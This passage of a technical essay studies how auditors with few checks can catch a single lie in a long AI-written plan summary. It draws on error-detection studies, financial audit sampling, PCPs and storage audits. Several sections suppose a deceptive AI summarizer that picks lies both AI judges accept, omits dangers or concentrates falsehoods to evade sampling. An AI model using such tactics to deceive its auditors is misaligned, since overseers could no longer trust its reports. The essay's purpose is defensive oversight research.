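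The closest measurements come from experiments that planted errors in other kinds of documents. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites the experiment for comparison and reports the share of errors the physicians caught.

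Other researchers have tested AI checkers on scientific papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) inserted 90 mistakes into papers about AI. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The table's last column gives the chance that checking 20 of 200 claims would catch one lie if s equalled the share of errors found.

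| Study | Checkers | Errors found | Chance of catching one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians | about 25–33% | 2.5–3.3% |
| *To Err Is Human* | One AI checker | 60% | 6.0% |
| Litvak | Weakest AI system | 30% | 3.0% |
| Litvak | Strongest AI system | 71% | 7.1% |
| Litvak | All AI systems pooled | 93% | 9.3% |

An auditor might do better than these checkers, who had to read whole documents without knowing which sentence to examine. But nobody chose these errors to exploit a particular checker's weaknesses. The results depend heavily on how hard the errors are to catch. Litvak had to discard his first batch because the AI models caught them too easily.

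The cardiology study is more like a spot check, because its verifier judged one claim at a time. A practising internist reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. All five were small deviations from the guideline, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of 170. A second AI judge had disputed 11 of the 100 claims, and three of those were wrong (27.3%). The other 89 were drawn at random from the undisputed claims, and two were wrong (2.2%). After correcting for the sample's larger share of disputed claims, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

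Because most of the claims the verifier saw were true, it could have missed far more than 3.2% of the false ones. The estimate implies that about 452 of the 14,274 claims it accepted were wrong, while it correctly flagged 284. If the two counts are comparable, it caught about 39% of the false claims, with an interval of 23% to 75%. More than half of its 606 objections did not identify genuine errors in the answer.

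Masimov and colleagues suggest sending human reviewers to the claims on which two AI judges disagree. That makes sense for ordinary mistakes, though the evidence is one expert's opinion of 11 disputed claims. A deceptive summarizer could look for a lie that both judges accept. If the grid auditor used all 20 checks on disputed claims, the auditor would never check that lie.

AI verifiers also do worse when the subject is harder. In simulations in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions and the smaller Haiku 4.5 decided whether to accept the answers. On one set of science questions, Haiku accepted 7 of 47 wrong initial answers unchanged. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers convincingly, Haiku accepted 18 of 198. On a harder exam, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers and 25%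 of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. If human auditors fail in the same way, checking a plan that is too difficult to understand could be much less useful than checking one that is only too long.

### Asking several people

People tend to miss rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed a larger share of the targets when there were fewer of them. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images were targets. Only 0.5% of the claims in the grid summary are false, and an auditor who has passed hundreds of true claims may stop expecting a false one.

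Having several people check the same claim can help, depending on how they combine their verdicts. If each of three people independently misses a false claim 60% of the time, a majority vote misses it 65% of the time. If one objection is enough to flag the claim, they miss it 22% of the time. In the image experiments, pooling usually reduced misses, but not in the condition where individuals already missed more than half. Flagging a claim after one objection produces more false alarms, so someone has to recheck each disputed claim.

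The checkers also need to differ in which errors they miss. Litvak ran the same AI models three times and found no additional errors, whereas pooling different systems raised the total from 71 to 93. People seem to differ a lot too. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared two sets of human annotations of errors in summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.34 when the annotations only had to overlap in location, and 0.20 when they also had to agree on the type of error. This could mean that two people would find more errors together, or only that they disagree about what counts as an error.

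If an auditor has time for only 20 checks, assigning three people to each claim cuts the sample to about seven claims. This usually lowers the chance of catching a single lie, as does repeating a quick check. Extra people make more sense for the few critical claims that the auditor would check anyway.

An auditor could also mix known false claims into the ones people check. This would keep the checkers alert and give an estimate of s, but each planted claim uses up a check. Litvak's first batch suggests that planted claims that are easy to spot would also make the checkers look better than they are.

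### Dangers the summary leaves out

If the plan disconnects a hospital's backup power line for six hours on the ninth day and the summary never mentions it, even perfect checks of all 200 claims in the summary would miss the omission.

AI systems already leave things out without intending to deceive. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a rate of invented statements of 1.47%. Another evaluation, listed in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, found omissions in 25 of 100 clinical summaries and invented statements in two.

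Many omissions are harmless. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts, but physicians who wrote the same notes by hand had left out the same items 58% of the time. The drafts also contained one invented statement, about a splint that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians removed it. They had a statement to question, which readers don't have when something is left out.

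AI checkers are particularly bad at noticing what is missing. In Litvak's experiment, the seven errors that no system found were all deletions. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested five types of remedy on AI judges of clinical notes, including different instructions and more votes per note. None made the judges good enough at finding omissions to be usable.

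People may not share this weakness. Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as plain factual errors, though both rates were low. They could see the patient's message and probably knew what a good reply should contain. Someone reading about an unfamiliar plan has much less information to help them notice an omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses legal drafting, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work.

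An easier option for an auditor with access to the plan is to sample from it instead of the summary. The auditor picks a step at random, asks whether it could do serious harm, and looks for it in the summary. This might reveal an omitted danger, but a plan has many more steps than its summary has claims. If the grid plan has 5,000 steps, 20 checks have a 0.4% chance of including the step that disconnects the hospital's line, and they leave no time to check any of the summary's 200 claims. If the auditor split the 20 checks equally, a false claim would have a 5% chance of being checked and an omitted step would have a 0.2% chance.

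The auditor can improve these odds by narrowing the list of steps to check. If a program finds 50 steps in the plan that disconnect something, checking 20 of them at random gives a 40% chance of including the hospital's line. That figure assumes the program recognises every such step, and the AI system that wrote the plan may have described one unusually. A danger can also be something the plan leaves out, such as a test of the backup batteries. To find that, the auditor needs a list of requirements from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier grid projects. The conference organiser doesn't have this problem because the list of requirements is complete, so every possible clash violates at least one of them.

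Another reply is to make the summarizer state that nothing is missing. The summary might have to include the claim "the plan disconnects no equipment except the items in claims 12 to 30". If the summary leaves out the hospital's line, that claim is false, so a spot check could catch the omission. A random draw of 20 claims would include this one about 10% of the time, or the auditor could decide in advance always to check it.

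Checking such a claim can take a long time, because the auditor has to search the whole plan for an exception. An auditor who can read only 100 of the 5,000 steps has a 2% chance of finding a single exception. These claims are therefore most useful where a program can do the search. They also cover only the kinds of danger that people thought to name, and they depend on words like "disconnect" having a fixed meaning.

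### True claims that mislead together

A summary can also include every relevant fact about each part of a plan and still mislead readers about the whole. Suppose claim 51 is "every substation has a battery that lasts eight hours" and claim 88 is "a repair crew can reach any substation within two hours". Both are true, and a reader will probably conclude that no substation will lose power. But the region has only two crews, and the plan changes the software at all twelve substations on the same night, so one fault could stop them all. *Flow-by-Flow* warns that a summary made entirely of statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by omission.

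An auditor who checks claims 51 and 88 separately will correctly pass both. Seeing them together might reveal the problem, but a random sample of 20 of the 200 claims includes both less than 1% of the time. Checking every pair isn't practical, since 200 claims form 19,900 pairs, and some misleading combinations require three or more claims.

It would be more practical to check what readers have concluded. Before approving the plan, they could write down the beliefs their decision depends on, such as "no substation will lose power for more than eight hours". The auditor would then compare these beliefs with the plan. Checking ten beliefs would use half the budget if each took as long as an ordinary check, which would cut each summary claim's chance of being checked from 10% to 5%. Most would probably take longer. People also don't notice everything they assume, so some false beliefs would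 never be written down.

### False conclusions from true claims

Sometimes the error is in the summary's reasoning. Suppose a summary correctly states, in three separate claims, that each of three communication links between the control room and the substations fails on one day in a thousand. It then concludes that all three will fail on the same day only once in a billion days. That conclusion is correct only if the failures are independent, but all three cables run through the same tunnel, where one fire could destroy them. If the list of claims to check contains only factual claims, a spot check cannot select the false conclusion.

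The auditor can require the summarizer to list each inference as a separate item, such as "these three failure rates imply a one-in-a-billion chance of losing all contact". To check an inference, the auditor assumes its premises are true and asks whether the conclusion could still be false. Adding 40 inferences would lengthen the list from 200 items to 240, so the chance that 20 random checks include any particular factual claim would fall from 10% to 8.3%, the same as for each inference.

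This takes a different skill from looking up a number, and people may not do it reliably. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. By 2022, Saunders and colleagues had found that criticism written by an AI model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. However, in a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, AI explanations made people faster but also led them to accept answers that were convincing but wrong.

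A person who sees only the inference about the three links may also have no reason to ask where the cables run. The item would be easier to check if the summarizer had to list its assumptions, because someone could then compare "the links have no common cause of failure" with a map. A program called a proof assistant can check a fully formal inference exactly, but somebody still has to check that the formal version means the same as the original. The proof assistant would confirm that three independent one-in-a-thousand chances multiply to one in a billion, even though all three cables run through one tunnel.

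## How financial auditors handle a single large misstatement

Financial auditors also judge long lists from small samples, and sometimes the people who wrote the lists are lying. A company's accounts may contain millions of entries, and its managers may have inflated just one of them. Under auditing standards, auditors deal with this mainly by examining all of the largest items and sampling randomly from the rest. This works well for accounts because each entry includes its amount, but a plan summary doesn't show how much each item matters.

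### What an audit sample can get wrong

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of American listed companies, separates two reasons an auditor might reach the wrong conclusion. Sampling risk is the chance that testing a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than testing every item the same way would. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to recognise a misstatement in a document. For the power-grid auditor, the 90% chance of drawing only true claims is sampling risk, and a check sensitivity below 1 is a nonsampling risk.

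According to the standard, good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That seems optimistic for plan summaries, given how many planted errors physicians and AI checkers missed, though accountants comparing invoices with a ledger may well do better. An amended paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026. According to the Ohio Society of CPAs (2025), the PCAOB postponed changes to AS 2315 along with QC 1000, a new quality control standard for audit firms. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026) confirms that the December date for QC 1000 still holds.

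The risk of incorrect acceptance is the chance that a sample leads the auditor to accept an account that is seriously wrong. The opposite mistake, incorrect rejection, mostly wastes time, because the auditor would ordinarily do more work and find that the account was right. An auditor who accepts a bad account has no similar reason to keep checking.

The tolerable misstatement is the largest error an account can contain before that error, combined with errors elsewhere, makes the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. An auditor might set it at $50,000 for an account with a $1,000,000 balance.

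Auditors also have to project the errors in a sample to the whole account. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample covers a twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is 20 times as large, or $60,000.

Projection gives sensible estimates when errors are spread fairly evenly, but not when there is only one. Suppose one of the 1,000 items is overstated by $60,000 and the others are correct. The auditor has a 5% chance of drawing that item and projecting a total overstatement of $1.2 million. Otherwise, the projection is zero. The average projection is $60,000, the correct total, but no single audit would produce a figure close to that. Similarly, a power-grid auditor who finds one false claim in 20 checks would project ten false claims in the summary, and one who finds none would project none.

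A larger clean sample doesn't solve the problem. In a PCAOB example of testing whether staff follow a required procedure, finding no deviations in 60 items may be enough to conclude that the deviation rate is no higher than 5%. Sixty clean checks of the grid summary would likewise support the conclusion that fewer than ten of its 200 claims are false. But if only one claim were a lie, the 60 checks would still miss it 70% of the time.

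### Missing evidence and isolated errors

ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, has nearly the same definitions and also requires projection. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, publishes a British version, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), which is stricter than AS 2315 about missing evidence for an account entry. If the auditor cannot carry out the planned test or a suitable alternative, the auditor must treat the entry as misstated. Under AS 2315, the auditor may leave an entry unexamined if counting it as misstated would not change the conclusion. The British rule is safer against a summarizer that can make evidence disappear.

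ISA 530 also lets auditors leave an "anomaly", an error that is demonstrably not representative of the rest, out of the projection. The FRC text limits this exception to extremely rare circumstances and requires the auditor to do extra work to reach a high degree of certainty. AS 2315 has no such exception. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large international firms and found that one banned the exception, while another let audit teams apply it without consulting anyone outside the team.

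A summarizer caught in a lie might call it an isolated slip, but that would be a poor reason to approve the plan, even if the other 199 claims are accurate. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), published for audits of federal agencies, says that auditors cannot assume that an instance of fraud or error is isolated. Under AS 2315, discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader look at its implications than discovering a mistake does.

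### Items too important to sample

The main protection against a concentrated misstatement is in paragraph .21 of AS 2315. Auditors should individually examine every item for which they judge that accepting some sampling risk is not justified, such as any item whose potential misstatement could by itself equal or exceed the tolerable misstatement. They then sample from the remaining items that need testing.

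Under this rule, if the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, the auditor always examines the item overstated by $60,000, instead of drawing it in one audit out of 20. That item must appear in the accounts at $60,000 or more, assuming that its true value isn't negative. The extra work is limited, because an account of $1,000,000 cannot contain more than 20 items of $50,000 or more.

All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues required or encouraged auditors to test every item above the tolerable misstatement. In GAO's example, the auditor tests every inventory item above $10 million, samples the rest, and combines the results. GAO also warns against projecting results from hand-picked items to untested ones. For example, an auditor who finds that the ten largest items are correct can't conclude anything from them about the small ones.

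Checking every recorded item would not reveal an item that nobody recorded. Paragraph .17 of AS 2315 therefore tells auditors who are looking for omissions to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To find purchases missing from the accounts, they might look at payments the company made after the end of the year. To find missing sales, they can pick shipments from the warehouse's shipping log and look for each one in the sales records. GAO points out that working in the other direction, from the sales records to the shipping documents, can expose invented sales but not missing ones.

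The grid auditor could do something similar to find the hospital whose backup power line the summary never mentions. The utility might already have a list of 40 customers that must not lose power. The auditor could draw ten of them at random and check how the plan affects each one's supply. This sample would have a 25% chance of including the hospital and, unlike a sample of the plan's steps, would come from a list that the AI system didn't write.

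### Sampling dollars instead of entries

For the items that remain, many auditors use monetary-unit sampling. They pick individual dollars at random and examine the items that contain them, so a $5,000 item is ten times as likely to be sampled as a $500 item. Christensen and colleagues found that this was the dominant method for testing account balances at the firms they surveyed.

Suppose the balance is $1,000,000, the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, and the auditor expects no errors and wants 95% confidence. The number of selections is

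3.0 × 1,000,000 / 50,000 = 60

The factor of 3.0 comes from the rule of three, applied to a balance in which 5% of the dollars are false.

Dividing the balance by 60 gives an interval of $16,667. The auditor starts at a random point in the first interval and selects every 16,667th dollar from there, as when drawing claims with unequal probabilities. Horgan traces this systematic method to survey sampling in the 1940s and its use in auditing to the 1970s.

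An item of $16,667 or more is too large to fit between two selected dollars, so the auditor is certain to draw it. A smaller item's chance of being drawn is its amount divided by the interval. The table shows what happens if a company invents one item and the auditor always recognises an invented item in the sample.

| Amount of the invented item | Chance that the auditor draws it | Average amount that escapes |
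|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3% | $485 |
| $5,000 | 30% | $3,500 |
| $8,333 | 50% | $4,167 |
| $15,000 | 90% | $1,500 |
| $16,667 or more | 100% | $0 |

Someone who invents a single item gets the most past the auditor, on average, by making it about $8,333, and even then the average amount that escapes is less than a tenth of the tolerable misstatement. The cheat has to invent many items to do serious damage. Ten invented items of $5,000 each would total $50,000, but the auditor would draw at least one of them about 97% of the time if the draws were independent.

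Someone falsifying accounts therefore does better to spread a large falsehood across many items than to put it all in one, while the summarizer does better to concentrate it. Monetary-unit sampling also has no cutoff like the one HealthSouth staff exploited, because every dollar in the balance has a chance of selection.

The fixed interval guarantees that a large item is in the sample. If the auditor drew 60 dollars independently, some would fall in the same item, as Horgan notes, and the auditor would miss an item of $16,667 about 36% of the time. But a fixed interval is risky if the company controls the order of the list. The company could place each of its ten invented items at the same point in a different interval. The auditor would then draw either all ten or none, and the chance of catching any would drop from 97% to 30%. The auditor can prevent this by shuffling the list before the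 selection.

If all 60 selections are correct, the projected overstatement is zero, but the auditor shouldn't conclude that the account contains no errors. According to the National Academies, ordinary statistical methods are unreliable here because they estimate uncertainty from the variation among the errors in the sample, and a sample without errors has no variation. Monetary-unit sampling instead gives an upper limit on the overstatement. When the sample has no errors, that limit is 3.0 times the sampling interval, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the account is overstated by less than $50,000.

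### Applying the method to the power-grid summary

Following paragraph .21, the grid auditor would check every critical claim and sample the rest. If ten claims are critical, ten checks remain for the other 190, each of which has a 5.3% chance of being sampled. The auditor then misses a lie about a critical claim only if the check fails to detect it. With a sensitivity of 0.7, the chance of catching such a lie rises from 7% under uniform sampling to 70%.

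Monetary-unit sampling gives a similar result if the auditor rates the claims in points instead of dollars. Suppose the ten critical claims get 100 points each and the other 190 get 5 points each, for a total of 1,950. With 20 selections, the interval is 97.5 points, so the auditor is certain to select every critical claim and has a 5.1% chance of selecting any particular minor one. With the same ratings, the rule that equalises expected losses would give each critical claim about a 95% chance and each minor claim about a 5.5% chance, so the auditors' simpler method is nearly as good here.

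If 40 claims are critical, 20 checks aren't enough. Financial auditors would not treat 20 as fixed, because they decide how much error they can tolerate and then calculate how many items to examine. AS 2315 justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm from a wrong decision. If the harm is too great, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data". For a change to a regional power grid, the auditor could make a strong case for at least 20 more checks.

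### Where claims differ from dollars

An account balance is a sum, so verifying part of it limits how much the total can be overstated. If an auditor has verified 90% of a $1,000,000 balance, the rest can be overstated by at most $100,000, again assuming that no true values are negative. A plan, however, may depend on every one of its critical claims, so an auditor who has verified 36 of 40 (also 90%) can still miss a lie that ruins the whole plan.

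Any number of a plan's claims can be critical. At most 20 items can each make up a twentieth of a balance, but a plan can depend on 150 separate facts and fail if any one of them is false. The auditor then has to check nearly everything. Some parts of a plan are totals, such as its costs or the hours of planned outages, and monetary-unit sampling should work for those about as well as in accounting.

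Auditors can also see the recorded size of each accounting entry. An invented sale that inflates profits by a large amount must be recorded as a large amount, which makes it more likely to be sampled. Understatements are harder to catch. If a company owes $60,000 but records the debt as $100, an auditor using a sampling interval of $16,667 has only a 0.6% chance of drawing it. GAO therefore reserves monetary-unit sampling for cases where an item's error cannot exceed its recorded amount. To find understated debts, it suggests sampling the company's later payments, where the full amount would appear.

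A critical claim that looks trivial is like the $60,000 debt recorded as $100. For example, the claim that the new relays use the same connectors as the old ones might get 5 points when it deserves 100. The grid's emergency procedures might reveal how much the connectors matter, just as later payments reveal the size of a debt. The auditor could list the facts those procedures rely on and check each one, however minor it looks in the summary. This works only for procedures the auditor knows about and understands, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of manipulated stakes.

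Financial auditors can also get evidence from outsiders. They ask customers to confirm what they owe, and a customer who owes nothing has good reason to object to an invented debt. If nobody replies, the FRC text suggests looking for later payments and evidence of where the money came from and which bills it settled. The grid auditor can ask the manufacturer how much load the old control system can carry. But no outsider has a record of what will happen when crews replace the software at twelve substations in one night, and most of the documents about that replacement may come from the AI that wrote the plan.

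People who falsify accounts also risk prison, but an AI summarizer faces no comparable legal penalty. Its developer can be fined or sued, which gives the developer a reason to look for lies but doesn't necessarily deter the summarizer from lying.

These other sources of assurance are a large part of why financial auditors can accept fairly weak samples. An appendix to AS 2315 describes the relationship as

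AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk that an intolerable misstatement remains after the audit. IR is the risk that such a misstatement arises, CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to stop it, and AP is the risk that other audit work, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, also misses it. TD is the risk of incorrect acceptance in the detailed tests, including the sample. The PCAOB presents the model as a planning aid, not a complete formula, and assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible.

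If the acceptable overall audit risk is 5%, inherent risk is 1, control risk is 0.5, and the risk that analytical procedures miss a material misstatement is 0.3, the auditor can accept a 33% risk of incorrect acceptance from the sample. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that 30% confidence in a sample could be enough when the other risks were low and the other tests effective, but that it required 95% when they were not.

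A cautious auditor of the grid plan would assume that the summarizer will lie, and set IR at 1. The 20 uniformly random checks leave a 90% risk of incorrect acceptance, even if they catch every lie in the claims checked. Other safeguards would then have to catch about 94% of lies to bring the overall risk down to 5%. If the auditor instead checks every critical claim with a sensitivity of 0.7, the other safeguards have to catch about 83%. That is still a high rate to require when the same AI system may have written both the plan and the evidence for it.

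## How probabilistically checkable proofs spread an error

Financial auditors choose a sample to suit the accounts as they are. Another way to deal with a concentrated error is to make the author rewrite the document in a format where one falsehood causes errors in many places. Computer scientists have known since 1992 how to do this for mathematical proofs. A computer can check the result, called a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), by reading a few random bits.

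A random check can easily miss a single error in an ordinary proof, just as it can miss the lie in the power-grid summary. Suppose the plan also replaces 100 street transformers over three nights, and 200 pairs of them back each other up, so the two in a pair cannot be off on the same night. To prove that a valid schedule exists, the planner writes down a night for each transformer, and a checker goes through the pairs. If no valid schedule exists, every schedule contains a clash, but it may contain only one. Checking one random pair then finds that clash with probability 1/200, or 1/N when there are N constraints.

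### What the PCP theorem guarantees

In a PCP, a prover writes out a proof as a long string of bits, and a program called the verifier reads a few of them and decides whether to accept. Arora and Barak, in *Computational Complexity*, give the formal definition. For a statement n bits long (n no longer means the number of claims here), it requires the following:

- The verifier runs in a reasonable time, uses O(log n) random bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, and reads a constant number of bits of the proof, however long the proof is.
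- If the statement is true, there is a proof that the verifier always accepts.
- If the statement is false, the verifier accepts any supposed proof with probability at most 1/2.

The last condition, called soundness, holds however the cheat arranges the errors. If the verifier runs the test 20 times with new random bits each time, it accepts a proof of a false statement with probability at most one in a million. By comparison, 20 checks of the transformer schedule miss a single clash 90% of the time.

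The PCP theorem shows that every statement in the class NP has proofs like this. NP contains the statements with reasonably short ordinary proofs that a computer can check in a reasonable time, including the claim that a valid transformer schedule exists. The theorem was a surprise. A few years earlier, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, whom Arora and Barak quote, had doubted that anything similar was possible because computation is "an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object". Changing one small step can turn a failed computation into a successful one.

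The limit on random bits keeps the proof to a manageable length, because a verifier with few possible random choices can look at only a limited number of places. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, point out that the verifier cannot use much less randomness either, or it could never read most of the proof. They also report that in an early version of the theorem, the verifier had to read around a million bits of the proof to reduce the error to about a half. Håstad later cut this to three bits, with an error only slightly above a half.

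A proof in a new format may look nothing like the original. Radhakrishnan and Sudan give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. A computer could quickly calculate three enormous whole numbers such that the hypothesis has a proof of at most 10,000 pages exactly when the largest number has a divisor between the other two. Someone could then prove the hypothesis by stating such a divisor. This shows how freely one can rewrite a proof without changing what it proves, although the new proof isn't yet a PCP.

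### A code that turns one difference into many

PCPs rely on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a string of bits. One of the simplest is the Hadamard code. It encodes the string 101 as eight bits, one for each possible selection of the string's three positions, including the empty selection. Each bit is 1 if the selected positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 if they contain an even number.

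| Positions selected | none | 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding of 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The strings 101 and 111 differ only in the middle bit, but their Hadamard encodings differ in four of eight places, the ones whose selections include position 2. If two strings of the same length differ at all, their encodings differ in exactly half of their places. So if two 200-bit strings differ in one bit, comparing them at one random position has a 1/200 chance of revealing the difference, while comparing their encodings at one random place has a 1/2 chance.

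However, the Hadamard code turns a 200-bit string into 2^200 bits, far too many for any computer to store. The full PCP theorem requires more compact encodings, but the Hadamard code is enough to show how they work.

### Testing an encoding that may be false

A dishonest prover doesn't have to write a valid encoding. Räcke's *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* distinguishes two ways a proof can be wrong. It may encode something that isn't a solution, or it may not be a valid encoding at all. Two different encodings are guaranteed to differ in half of their places only if both are valid, so the verifier also has to test for validity.

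Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, studied tests of this kind. Write f(x) for the bit that the proof gives for selection x. Adding two selections x and y gives the selection of positions that are in exactly one of them. In a valid Hadamard encoding, it is always true that

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The verifier picks x and y at random, reads the three bits and checks the equation. In the encoding of 101, for example, the selections "2, 3" and "1, 2" both have the bit 1, and they add up to "1, 3", which has the bit 0, as it should. If a cheat changes the bit for "1, 2" to 0, this check fails, as do 18 of the 64 possible choices of x and y.

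Reading two bits would not be enough, because some badly corrupted strings match a valid encoding at any two places. For a test that reads three bits, the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that a string fails with probability at least 2δ/9 if it differs from every valid encoding in at least a fraction δ of its places. The notes mention a sharper analysis that raises this bound to δ.

But if the cheat changes only one bit of an encoding with 2^200 bits, the test will almost certainly miss it, which is the same problem as the single lie. The test can show only that a string is probably close to a valid encoding, so the verifier needs to read the string in a way that small changes can't affect.

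To find f(x), the bit for selection x, the verifier picks a random selection x′ and adds the bits for x′ and x + x′. In a valid encoding, the sum equals f(x). Each position is random on its own, so if 1% of the string is corrupted, both bits are correct at least 98% of the time. A cheat who alters only the bit that would expose the falsehood gains almost nothing, because the verifier hardly ever reads that bit directly. Altering enough bits to mislead the verifier often would make the string fail the linearity test.

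### One false equation among 200

The verifier must still check whether the encoded string is a solution. Arora and Barak show how to do this for a list of equations whose unknowns are bits. Each equation sums products of pairs of unknowns, and a computer can translate the transformer problem into this form. The prover supplies two Hadamard encodings, one of the solution and one of the products of every pair of its bits.

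The verifier first runs the linearity test on both strings. It then checks that the second string encodes the products of the bits encoded in the first. To do this, it multiplies two random entries from the first string and compares the result with the matching entry in the second. If the encoded products are wrong, each comparison fails at least a quarter of the time, so ten comparisons expose the mismatch at least about 94% of the time.

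Finally, the verifier flips a coin for each equation, adds together the equations whose coins come up heads, and checks the sum. If only one of 200 equations is false, the sum is false exactly when that equation's coin comes up heads, which is half the time. Checking one equation at random would find the error only 0.5% of the time.

Adding up about 100 equations would normally take about 100 times as much work as checking one. The second encoding already contains every possible sum of products, so the verifier can instead look up the one it needs by reading two bits. Without the earlier tests, the prover could write any convenient value in that encoding.

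Altogether, this verifier accepts a false proof at most 80% of the time, and four runs reduce that limit to 41%. The proof is still impossibly long, because a solution with only 20 bits has 400 products, and the Hadamard encoding of those has 2^400 bits.

### Dinur's gap amplification

*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) proves the full theorem by gradually raising the share of broken constraints. It starts with the transformer problem in its usual mathematical form, which is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. If the problem has no solution, every attempt breaks at least one constraint, but that may be only 1/N of a list of N constraints.

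Each round replaces the list of constraints with a longer one. If the old list had a solution, the new one does too. If it didn't, the smallest share of constraints that any attempted solution violates at least doubles, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. Six doublings would raise that share from 0.5% to 32% if the ceiling were that high. The ceiling may be much lower, but it doesn't depend on the length of the list, so a constant number of checks is enough once the share reaches it. The list grows by at most a fixed factor in each round, and the process needs only about log N rounds, so the final length stays manageable.

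A round has three steps, which the transformer example can illustrate. The first step adds dummy links, which can never be broken, to make the network well connected. This slightly lowers the share of broken constraints.

The second step, amplification, expands each transformer's entry to list not only its own night but also the nights of all transformers within a certain number of links. Each new constraint compares the entries at the two ends of a path of t links. The entries must agree wherever they overlap, and the nights they list must not clash. A single clash in the old schedule now affects many paths. A cheat could try to hide it by listing different nights for the same transformer in different entries, but then many overlapping entries would disagree. The share of broken constraints rises by a factor of roughly √t.

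The entries are now longer, however, so the verifier has to read more bits to compare two of them. The third step replaces each large constraint with several small ones, using a short extra proof that the large one holds. An inefficient encoding is acceptable here because each extra proof covers only a fixed number of bits. Guruswami, Opršal and Sandeep write in *Revisiting Alphabet Reduction in Dinur's PCP* that this step loses a constant factor of the gain. With t large enough, the amplification more than makes up for both losses.

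Dinur writes that a PCP "must be erroneous in many places when attempting to prove a falsity". Her method can also keep the proof fairly short, at n times a power of log n.

### Audits of stored files

Researchers have also combined spot checks with error-correcting codes to check that a storage company still has a customer's files. The company might delete data that nobody seems to use and sell the space again, or hide an accidental loss. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) proposed that the customer ask the company to prove it has a random set of blocks from the file.

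*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* gives the example of a file of 10,000 blocks. If 1% of them are corrupted, checking 460 random blocks detects the damage more than 99% of the time. The same number of checks is enough for a million blocks with 1% corrupted. But if only one block is corrupted, 460 checks find it 4.6% of the time in the smaller file and about 0.05% of the time in the larger one. Even damage this small matters, because a single wrong bit can make an encrypted file useless.

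The remedy is to encode the file before uploading it. The customer might divide it into groups of 100 blocks and add eight check blocks to each, so that any 100 of the 108 can restore the group. To destroy data, an attacker then has to damage at least nine blocks in one group. In a file of 108,000 blocks, 460 random checks would find at least one of those nine only about 4% of the time, so the customer also has to conceal which blocks belong together by shuffling and encrypting them. An attacker who can't target a group has to damage a large part of the file to be confident of destroying anything, and random checks are likely to detect that much damage. Ateniese and colleagues report that, with reasonable settings, encoding reduced the guarantee's error from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

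In *PORs*, Juels and Kaliski (2007) similarly combine an error-correcting code with spot checks. They hide random check values, called sentinels, among the encrypted blocks and later ask for some of them. If the storage company alters three random bits, the sentinels will probably miss it, but the code repairs the file. If it corrupts 20% of the file, the code may fail, but each sentinel has about a one in five chance of revealing the damage, so 20 of them reveal it about 99% of the time. Juels and Kaliski estimate that the encoded file can be as little as 15% larger than the original.

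A modest amount of redundancy can protect a stored file, but it could not protect the grid summary. The file's owner has the correct version and encodes it before anyone else touches it, whereas the summarizer would both write the summary and encode it. Like a commitment, a storage audit cannot expose a lie that was in the file from the start.

### Committing to the encoded proof

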